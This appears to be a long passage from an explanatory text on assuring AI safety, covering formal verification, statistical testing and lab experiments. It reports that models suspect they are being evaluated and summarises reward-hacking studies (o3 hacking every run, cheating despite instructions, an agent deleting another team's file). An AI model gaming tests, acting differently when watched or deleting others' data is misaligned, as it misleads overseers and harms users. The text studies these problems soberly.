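In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that biology has no complete set of symbolic rules. On this view, the only way to predict precisely what a new virus does to a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

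Omohundro replied, in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), that nobody had proposed a system to determine which sequences are safe for humans, and that the idea was only to enforce an approved list. This is a good defence of the narrow machine, but it doesn't accurately describe what the advocates wrote. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI for biochemical design to produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and the 2024 paper includes the broad version as a worked example. Dickson's objection is sound against the broad version but mostly doesn't apply to the narrow one.

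Ammann, another co-author of the framework, offers a more ambitious defence, which is that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as it includes everything that could really happen, even if it also includes things that couldn't. For example, suppose a car needs two seconds and 15 metres to stop. Nobody can predict where a pedestrian will walk, but a model can allow for every path at up to 3 metres per second. The pedestrian could then come 6 metres closer while the car brakes, so a car that must stay 2 metres away until it stops has to start braking when the pedestrian is 23 metres away. The proof that this distance is enough holds whatever the pedestrian intends, provided they don't move faster than the model allows.

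If the model also allows for someone stepping out from behind any parked van, this kind of caution means the car must drive very slowly past every van.

Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. Instead of simulating a body, one could take every protein that the virus codes for and every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus into a cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts. It wouldn't cover a gene for a toxin, which can do harm without a virus. And the model of each pair could never miss a way in, which Ammann concedes is beyond current capabilities. Ammann is right that safety doesn't require a full simulation. But the car example works because engineers can put a trustworthy upper bound on how fast people can move, and nobody yet has a similarly conservative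 model of infection.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible if AI can be dangerous, since a dangerous AI would need to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans. I don't think this follows, because such an AI needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan, using a model that people can audit.

The two sides hardly disagree about applying the proposal to society. Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot's answer will never misinform, when a reader might post it anywhere and a true statement can mislead out of context. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Better candidates are electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that people already understand well. Limiting the proposal to such systems makes it more credible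 but excludes many of the AI systems that people worry about most.

### Starting conditions that nobody can measure

Even a perfect set of rules needs data about the present. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics.

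Ammann replies that only exact predictions need exact measurements. If the car measures its distance from the pedestrian to within half a metre, it can start braking half a metre earlier. To keep a machine below 50 degrees, engineers need a limit on its temperature, not the position of every molecule. This answers the objection except where small measurement errors grow quickly, so Ammann restricts the approach to domains that chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate.

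### Guarantees that run out

Dickson expects guarantees to cover rough approximations of the world, and only for short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that shows why time matters. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system proved safe for $n$ steps will really be safe with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1%, that is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000.

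Ammann's answer is a design in which short-term guarantees are enough. An advanced AI controls the system, with a simpler controller as backup. The verifier repeatedly proves that the backup could still rescue the system after the next couple of steps, so it doesn't have to prove that the AI will always behave safely. If the verifier can't prove this, the backup takes over. A separate monitor also switches control to the backup when the world diverges from the model's predictions.

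Monitoring the model and switching to a backup controller when it fails is probably the best of the replies, because it replaces one impossible forecast with a series of manageable ones. It requires a safe state to return to. A car usually has one because it can stop, but a backup controller cannot retrieve a strand of DNA that has left the building. The monitor also has to detect when the model has gone wrong, which raises the old problem of recognising unfamiliar conditions.

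A critic who had attended the workshop where the framework took shape commented under Ammann's post that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. The complaint is understandable given the word "guaranteed", but it seems unfair. The guarantee depends on the model, so it makes sense to keep checking the model.

### Proofs that anyone can check

Tegmark and Omohundro value proofs because people can check a proof from an AI they don't trust, using a program as short as 300 lines of Python. They also argue that proof is the *only* path to controllable AI. If a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, they reason, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. That is correct if no proof exists, but a system may still be safe when nobody has found a proof, since the shortest one might be far too long to write down.

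Dickson raises a more practical problem. A customer may check every line of a proof about a DNA synthesiser and still not know whether the proof describes the machine on the bench, which might have a faulty transistor or a hidden back door. The customer can't inspect the machine behind an online chatbot at all. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system running on tamper-resistant hardware. But Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) still lists this among the problems that need further work, so Dickson has the stronger argument for now.

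### Limits on the probability of harm

Dickson also says that advocates want failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can allow some probability of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on reaching zero. Dickson is right that a 1% chance of making a pathogen is much less interesting than no chance, but a proven limit of one in a billion would still be very interesting.

Calculating such a limit is difficult when nobody knows which model of the world is right. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the framework, has proposed an AI that keeps many theories $T$ and weighs them by how well they explain the data $D$. Its estimate of the probability of harm is the weighted average

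$$P(\text{harm} \mid D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\; P(\text{harm} \mid T)$$

Every term in the sum is at least zero, so the average can't be smaller than the term for the true theory $T^*$. Therefore

$$P(\text{harm} \mid T^*) \;\le\; \frac{P(\text{harm} \mid D)}{P(T^* \mid D)}$$

Suppose there are three theories about a chemical plant:

| Theory | Weight | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
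| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 100% |

The average is about 1.3%. If B is true, the real risk is 2%, so a guard that relied on the average would underestimate it. The formula gives a limit of 14%, which is correct but loose. A more cautious guard could use the worst prediction of any theory with a weight of at least 5%. That gives exactly 2%, but the guard would still let a disaster through if C were true.

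The protection therefore depends on whether the list includes the true theory, or one at least as pessimistic, and gives it enough weight. The exact weights are usually impossible to compute, so Bengio's approach trains large neural networks to approximate them. The approximation should improve with more computing power. Ammann notes that an estimate of this kind can't be trusted at any given moment, because the search may have missed an important possibility. Such limits are a sensible way to handle disagreement among known theories, but they give much less protection against a danger that no theory includes.

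### ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

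The programme has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI was improving faster than expected, so ordinary models would soon have the abilities the programme had planned to develop. ARIA moved £18 million from that work into tools for modelling and proof. It then cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

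The results so far are mostly theory, tools and groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several theory projects as closed and others as active, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections in systems such as power grids. ARIA was still inviting cybersecurity proposals in September 2026.

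In early 2025 the critic from the workshop called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter reasonably answered that the framework was less than a year old. A verified firewall, however useful, wouldn't settle the argument with Dickson, who never doubted that people can prove things about software. ARIA still hopes to apply the framework later to energy, transport and medical devices, which would be a real test of it.

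### What cheap proofs change

Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected it to give major help with the whole approach only once it reached superintelligence, if at all. AI has quickly become useful for proofs, as Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries show. The verifier used to take a great deal of work, but for ordinary code it is becoming the part of the framework that takes the least. AI could now plausibly verify the checking software for the narrow DNA synthesiser.

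Formal verification helps much less with the physical world. Dickson points out that NASA's engineers used it on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Even perfect proofs about the code would therefore leave about 80% of the risk.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't reduce the work of building an accurate world model. A proof checker catches an AI's bad proofs, but it can't detect a bad model of how viruses enter cells, which someone has to test by experiment. The proofs about software libraries avoided this problem because the world they modeled was a processor and an operating system, which people had designed to follow written rules.

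AI can still help with modelling by searching the scientific literature, drafting models and looking for cases that break them. Given how much AI now contributes to research, Dickson looks too pessimistic in doubting that even vast numbers of expert-level AIs would make much difference. But faster drafting leaves people with more models to check. Ammann expects that as proof becomes easier, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is building tools to help people audit them.

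## Statistical testing and how much failure-free operation is enough

When nobody can prove that a system is safe, engineers can still run it many times and count the failures. If there are none, a short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. This works well for moderate levels of reliability, but demonstrating the reliability that people expect of aircraft usually takes more testing than anyone can do.

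### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A high $p$ makes a clean record unlikely, so a tester can reject every value of $p$ for which that chance is below 5%. The highest value left satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which gives

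$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The 95% bound rises to about $4.7/n$ if the tests produce one failure and about $6.3/n$ if they produce two.

SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 of its simulated encounters. If those were a random sample of the encounters in its domain, the rule puts the rate of later braking at no more than 3/25, or 12%. The exact bound is 11%, because the rule is slightly off for so few trials. SMIRK still hit the pedestrian in two of the encounters, which is consistent with a true collision rate of up to 23%.

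By the rule of three, SMIRK's makers would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails to brake in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. To show a failure rate below one in a million, they would need about 3 million. If the detector got all of 10,000 images right, the rule would put its error rate below 0.03%, a much tighter bound than the margin of 1.2 percentage points that Hoeffding's inequality gives for the same number of images.

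The 95% means that a brake with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that this particular brake meets the bound also depends on how likely it was to meet it before the test.

Some safety-critical systems have passed tests of this kind. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates that a system must handle about 46,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act) without failing to give 99% confidence that its probability of failure per demand is below one in 10,000. Engineers ran such a test on the software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

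### One failure in a billion flights

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a much stricter target in 1993. Their system may fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a 10-hour flight, so it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. A tester should expect to wait this long for the first failure:

| Units running in parallel | Expected time to the first failure |
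|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure is very weak evidence about the failure rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per 10 billion hours would take 30 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 10,000 units running continuously.

Testing faster than real time helps if the system rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years would shrink to 1.3 years. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so this saves no time. Makers of an emergency brake can test for missed pedestrians by simulating one encounter after another and skipping the uneventful driving. But ghost braking can happen during uneventful driving, so tests for it must include that driving.

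A few programs are small enough to test on every input, which makes statistics unnecessary. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, estimates that a 32-core computer could take less than a day to test all of the about 134 million input combinations for a program that reads three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags. The radar half of SMIRK might be simple enough to test this way.

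Another idea is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 98% to 0.08% as its developers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs show up more and more rarely.

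### Two unreliable parts instead of one reliable part

Engineers often make hardware highly reliable by duplicating it. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. Testing each detector separately would take only a few thousand trials.

Littlewood reports experiments in which separately written programs did not fail independently. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others for every program. Suppose 1% of scenes are hard, and two detectors each miss 10% of the pedestrians in those scenes and none elsewhere. Each detector then misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses within hard scenes are independent, both miss 1% of the pedestrians there, or one in 10,000 overall. That is 100 times the one in a million predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates.

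Littlewood suggests a better combination, in which a simple backup supports a complex main system. Testers estimate how often the main system fails, and assessors estimate the probability that the backup has any fault at all. If these are independent, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{main system fails}) \times P(\text{backup is imperfect})$$

If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. The backup has to be simple enough for a proof to justify the 1%. In a car, the main system could be a learned detector and the backup a few lines of radar code, but only for hazards that radar can recognise.

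### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing has only about even odds of running for another $t_0$ hours. Their argument is Bayesian, and a simple version starts by treating every failure rate $\lambda$ as equally likely. After $t_0$ clean hours, the chance of surviving another $t$ is

$$\int_0^\infty t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

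This is one half when $t = t_0$, and one in eleven when $t$ is ten times as long. A year without failure is therefore weak evidence that a system will run for ten more without failure, unless there is some other reason to trust it. Some aircraft systems have proved extremely reliable over decades of service, but Littlewood stresses that this is very different from demonstrating their reliability before the first flight.

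### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same statistics to driverless cars for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse, its makers need this many miles without a death:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-0.95)}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. (Driverless fleets are now much larger than that, which reduces the years but not the miles.)

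The benchmark fatality rate also changes over time, which changes the number of miles required. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which would require about 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would require 294 million.

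Less severe events are more common, so they take far fewer miles to measure:

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate to within 20%, if it is about the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

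A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing the test in the first row, which requires 275 million miles without a death. A car ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Counting crashes instead of deaths would be much easier, but a car could have few minor crashes and still be unusually likely to cause fatal ones.

### Three assumptions

Like Hoeffding's inequality, these calculations assume that the tests resemble actual use and that the trials are independent. They also assume that the system doesn't change.

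When the mix of inputs the system will receive in use is unknown, Ashmore suggests running the tests under several plausible mixes. This multiplies the work but is often feasible for small programs.

The independence assumption fails when tests are near copies of one another. If 3,000 tests consist of 100 scenes with 30 trivial variations each, the evidence may be closer to that from 100 independent trials, with a bound closer to 3% than to 0.1%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for dependence by modelling a second unknown, the probability that a trial fails if the previous one did.

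The third assumption is the hardest for learned systems to meet, because their developers keep retraining them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that testing must use the same version of the software to support a reliability claim. Littlewood recommends treating even an ordinary program as new after every fix, because a bad fix can make it worse by any amount.

Retraining is more worrying than a typical bug fix. A programmer who corrects one line can often show that most of the program never uses it. Retraining can change millions of parameters at once, so a detector that has learned to recognise wheelchairs may have become worse at recognising prams. Under the strict rule, a company that retrained its detector after 275 million failure-free miles would have to start again from zero, and if it retrained every month it would never accumulate enough miles.

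### Conservative Bayesian inference

Starting from zero seems wasteful when the new version closely resembles the old one or engineers had good reasons to trust the system before testing. Bayesian inference can use such reasons. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete distribution, and when failures are rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's exact shape.

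In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs they can defend, then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would produce. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that a car's death rate per mile is at most $\varepsilon = 1.09\times10^{-10}$, one hundredth of the human rate $p = 1.09\times10^{-8}$. The claim to support is that the car's rate is at most $p$.

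The worst prior puts probability $\theta$ on exactly $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind to expose by driving it. After $n$ miles without a death, confidence in the claim is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

If $\theta$ is 90% and $n$ is 69 million, this comes to

$$\frac{0.9\times0.99}{0.9\times0.99 + 0.1\times0.47} \approx 95\%$$

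So 69 million miles are enough, instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million.

The saving is less impressive than it looks, because most of the confidence comes from the prior. Anyone who is 90% sure that the car is 100 times as safe as a human driver is already at least 90% sure that it's at least as safe as one. The 69 million miles raise that figure by only five points.

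Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simulations, on the verification of simple safety subsystems that don't use learning, and on how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be sound. This is reasonable for a new model of a familiar device, but a new kind of learned system has few predecessors, so a prior of 90% would be hard to defend. The method at least prevents hidden optimism. For instance, with these prior beliefs, no number of failure-free miles can support the claim that the car is *more* than 100 times as safe as human drivers.

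Zhao and colleagues' method also requires many more miles than Kalra and Paddock's once failures occur. After 43 deaths, supporting a claim that the car is 20% safer than human drivers requires 79 billion miles, even with the 90% prior, compared with about 5 billion by Kalra and Paddock's method.

The same approach partly addresses the problem of retraining. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles and the company releases an update. If the assessor is certain that the update is no worse, the old miles count in full. With 99% confidence, the update needs another 19 million clean miles. With 80%, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The old version needed fewer because the assessor started with a strong belief that it was 100 times as safe as human drivers, whereas the assessor believes only that the update is probably no worse than the old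 version. To justify 99% confidence, a developer would need evidence about how retraining usually affects this kind of system, such as a long history of updates that broke nothing.

The records must also distinguish between types of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the monitor is good, and it then fails once. If the log records only "one failure", further failure-free operation can restore that confidence. But if the log records the failure as a false alarm, confidence can fall to zero and never recover. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs allowed for the possibility that a good monitor never raises false alarms, in which case a single false alarm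 proves that this monitor isn't good.

So the less detailed log leads to a more reassuring conclusion about the same monitor. The permanent zero is surely too pessimistic for most real monitors, and it disappears if the assessor can justify even a tiny minimum rate for each type of failure. But the example is a good reason to log missed pedestrians and ghost braking separately.

### Rare outputs of language models

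A language model can answer so many requests that even very rare behaviour matters. If testers try 100,000 random requests and see no dangerous answer, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of three dangerous answers per 100,000 requests. At that rate, a model answering a billion requests daily would give 30,000 dangerous answers a day.

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed by concentrating on the requests most likely to cause failures. To correct for this, it weights each result by the request's probability in use divided by its probability in the test, as in domain adaptation.

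Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about only one drug, which comes up in one request in 100,000, and does so in 2% of those requests. The overall rate is two in 10 million, so random testing would need 15 million requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A tester who writes 1,000 realistic requests about the drug would see about 20 cases and could estimate the overall rate by multiplying 2% by 1/100,000. However, the tester has to know which drug to ask about. If the model gives equally bad advice about a second drug that nobody tested, the estimate will be too low, and the test data won't show the error.

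Testers can also use the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible answers to calculate how likely a prompt is to produce a specific bad answer, even if it never does so during the test. If the highest such probability is one in 100 million among 100 prompts and one in a million among 10,000 prompts, the trend suggests one in 10,000 among a million prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that such forecasts could work for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

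Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with extrapolating from a model's activations. Importance sampling did better on the small models they tested, and both methods beat plain random sampling.

Each method replaces some testing with prior evidence. For importance sampling, testers need to know how often each kind of request occurs in use and roughly where the failures are. For extrapolation, they need a reason to think that the trend continues, and a few prompts that behave unlike the others could break it. Both methods also require a reliable way to recognise bad answers, and testers have to measure how reliable it is. If an automated grader catches only 80% of bad answers, $n$ tests with no detected failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of $3.75/n$ instead of $3/n$.

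### Right once and right every time

A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so a correct answer on one try doesn't show that the model will be correct on the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

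Two models can both score 97% on a single try per question but differ in how consistently they fail. One might always fail the same 3% of questions and always answer the other 97% correctly. The other might have an independent 3% chance of failing any question on any try, so over ten tries it would answer only about 74% of the questions correctly every time. The first model's failures are much easier to find and work around.

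Kelly and colleagues built their questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so 86% doesn't measure reliability in ordinary use. But an AI agent that takes hundreds of steps needs to be right repeatedly, so the consistent score is the more relevant of the two for such an agent.

### Models that suspect a test

Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which a pedestrian detector can't do. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

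This doesn't show that suspicion made the model behave better. But if suspicion does affect behaviour, the tests no longer represent real use. Suppose testers run 10,000 trials without a failure. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. If the model suspected a test in 96% of the trials, only 400 trials measure how it behaves without that suspicion, and the upper bound on its failure rate without suspicion rises to 0.75%.

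Even that figure is optimistic, because a model may suspect it is being tested without its output showing this, and the 400 trials may differ from real use in other ways. More trials of the same kind would shrink both bounds but would not make the tests more like real use. Testers could instead build trials from real requests and check whether the model's outputs express this suspicion about as often in trials as in use.

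## Laboratory experiments on trained models

A statistical test estimates how often a system fails on one kind of input, but it doesn't show why the system fails or how it behaves on other kinds. Experimenters can investigate both by training a model several times and varying one factor between runs, or by testing it on inputs for which two explanations of its good scores imply different outputs.

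### Same data, same score, different networks

Training starts from random parameter values. A number called the seed determines them, and developers usually pick it arbitrarily. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained sets of networks that differed only in the seed, then compared the networks on ordinary held-out data and on stress tests, which probe for a particular weakness.

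One set contained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Another contained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger collection. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
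| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 score almost the same on ordinary images, but their scores on pixelated images vary 24 times as much. If those scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies would typically be about 11 points apart. Scores on ordinary images barely predicted which copies would do well on pixelated ones, so a developer who keeps the copy with the best held-out score is choosing more or less at random for performance on pixelated images.

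D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They looked for this in several other systems:

- **Eye disease:** they tested ten copies of a network on 287 images from a type of camera that was absent from training. The scores varied more than on 3,712 ordinary test images, by more than the smaller sample would explain.
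- **Skin conditions:** the accuracy of ten copies varied suspiciously for one skin type out of four (p = 0.03). With four types tested, chance alone would produce a result that strong about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.
- **Pronouns:** 100 versions of the language model BERT all scored between 96.0% and 96.5% at working out whom a pronoun refers to. Their reliance on gender stereotypes about professions varied much more. Its correlation with the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

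A flaw that every copy shares has a different cause. In one study of skin lesions, a network relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious ones. Relying on ink improves the score on ordinary test images, so networks trained from every seed should learn to do it. Most of the drop in scores in the table is also shared across seeds. Pixelation lowers the average ResNet-50's score by about 56 points, and no choice of seed recovers more than a few of them.

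These networks are old and the image corruptions are severe, so the experiments don't measure how much two networks trained with different seeds would differ on a real road. But they do show that evidence about one may not apply to the other. If SMIRK's developers retrained their detector with a new seed, the new version might make the same number of errors on the test images but do much worse on the woman under the umbrella.

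### Photographs from somewhere else

Cameras rarely produce pixelated images, so researchers have also tested models on shifts that arise naturally. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a new set of test photographs, by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images, although models that did better on the old images also tended to do better on the new ones. WILDS, released in 2021, is a collection of ten data sets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue images from a new hospital. Models trained with standard methods were again substantially less accurate after the shift.

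Larger and more varied training data help a great deal. BiT scored twice as high as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, matched a standard network's 76% accuracy on ImageNet but scored 72% on ObjectNet, where the standard network scored 33%.

It is hard to define a shift for a model trained on much of the web. A good score may mean that the model copes with new conditions, or only that the training data already included them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, recent models' scores drop across repeated tries and close variants. This suggests that the models still fail on some tasks similar to familiar ones, though the drop combines inconsistency with sensitivity to wording.

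### The agent that runs past the coin

A model can also keep all its skill after a distribution shift but use it to pursue the wrong goal. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and collects a coin. In Langosco and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

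The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies competently, but it often missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation. The training rewards had not favoured either goal, because collecting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in every training level.

More varied training levels reduce the problem. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels, and the larger the share of these levels, the less often the agent ignored the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment with a smaller change. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the training levels later found coins anywhere in a level.

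*CoinRun* (2023) reports a fix in which an agent with a different learning algorithm kept learning in the changed levels, without receiving rewards there, and went for the coin. The original rewards fit both getting the coin and reaching the end, so some bias in the algorithm must have led the agent to the coin. That bias suited this game, but another designer might have wanted the agent to reach the end.

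Moving the coin showed that the agent doesn't simply pursue coins, but the same runs fit "reach the end wall", "keep going right" and perhaps a bundle of habits that nobody would call a goal. The word "goal" can therefore suggest more than the experiment showed. The experiment used a small game, so it can't show how often larger systems do this. It does show that an agent can have the wrong goal even when its score is high and its reward is correct.

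### How often current models hack their rewards

Whereas the CoinRun agent lost reward by ignoring the coin, a model that engages in reward hacking gains reward without doing what its designers intended. Language models that write code have become the main subjects of experiments on reward hacking, because both their training and their work rely on automatic tests, which a bad program can pass.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, describes one task on which OpenAI's o3 eventually hacked the reward in every run. The task comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, another set of tasks. METR suggests that the scoring function may have been easier to bypass on RE-Bench because the model could see all of it. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder,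 and METR ran the model with different software on the two sets.

METR also tried asking for better behaviour. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the research institute MIRI, reprints the results. On one task, the hacking rate was 80% both with the original instructions and with "Please do not cheat" added. It was 95% when the instructions asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. The rates are all multiples of five, which suggests small samples, so the rise to 95% may be chance. But unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation for the hacking.

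Rates from 2026 vary widely. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that use software tools. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports results from the safety company Gray Swan. The two middle rows of the table come from Rogero's survey.

| Who measured | What they tested | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Several models on tool-use tasks | From 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
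| METR | Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of the MirrorCode tasks | Attempted in about 80% of runs |
| Cursor | 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on repairs to existing software | 63% of successful repairs retrieved a known solution |
| Gray Swan | 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant | From 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

The rows aren't comparable because the tasks and the definitions of hacking differ. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, counted looking up an existing answer as hacking and used another AI model to judge. In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. That is bad conduct, but arguably closer to carelessness than to gaming a score. 25 scenarios are also few, even with repeats, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on similar tasks could easily be several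 times 0.8%.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures hacking without requiring anyone to judge each run. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file reader to a whole operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that checked whether the features worked together. Every leading agent scored near the maximum on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. However, an agent that tries but fails to make the parts of a kernel work together is also counted as hacking, which could be one reason why the smaller models look worse. Rogero finds the evidence mixed on whether more capable models hack more often.

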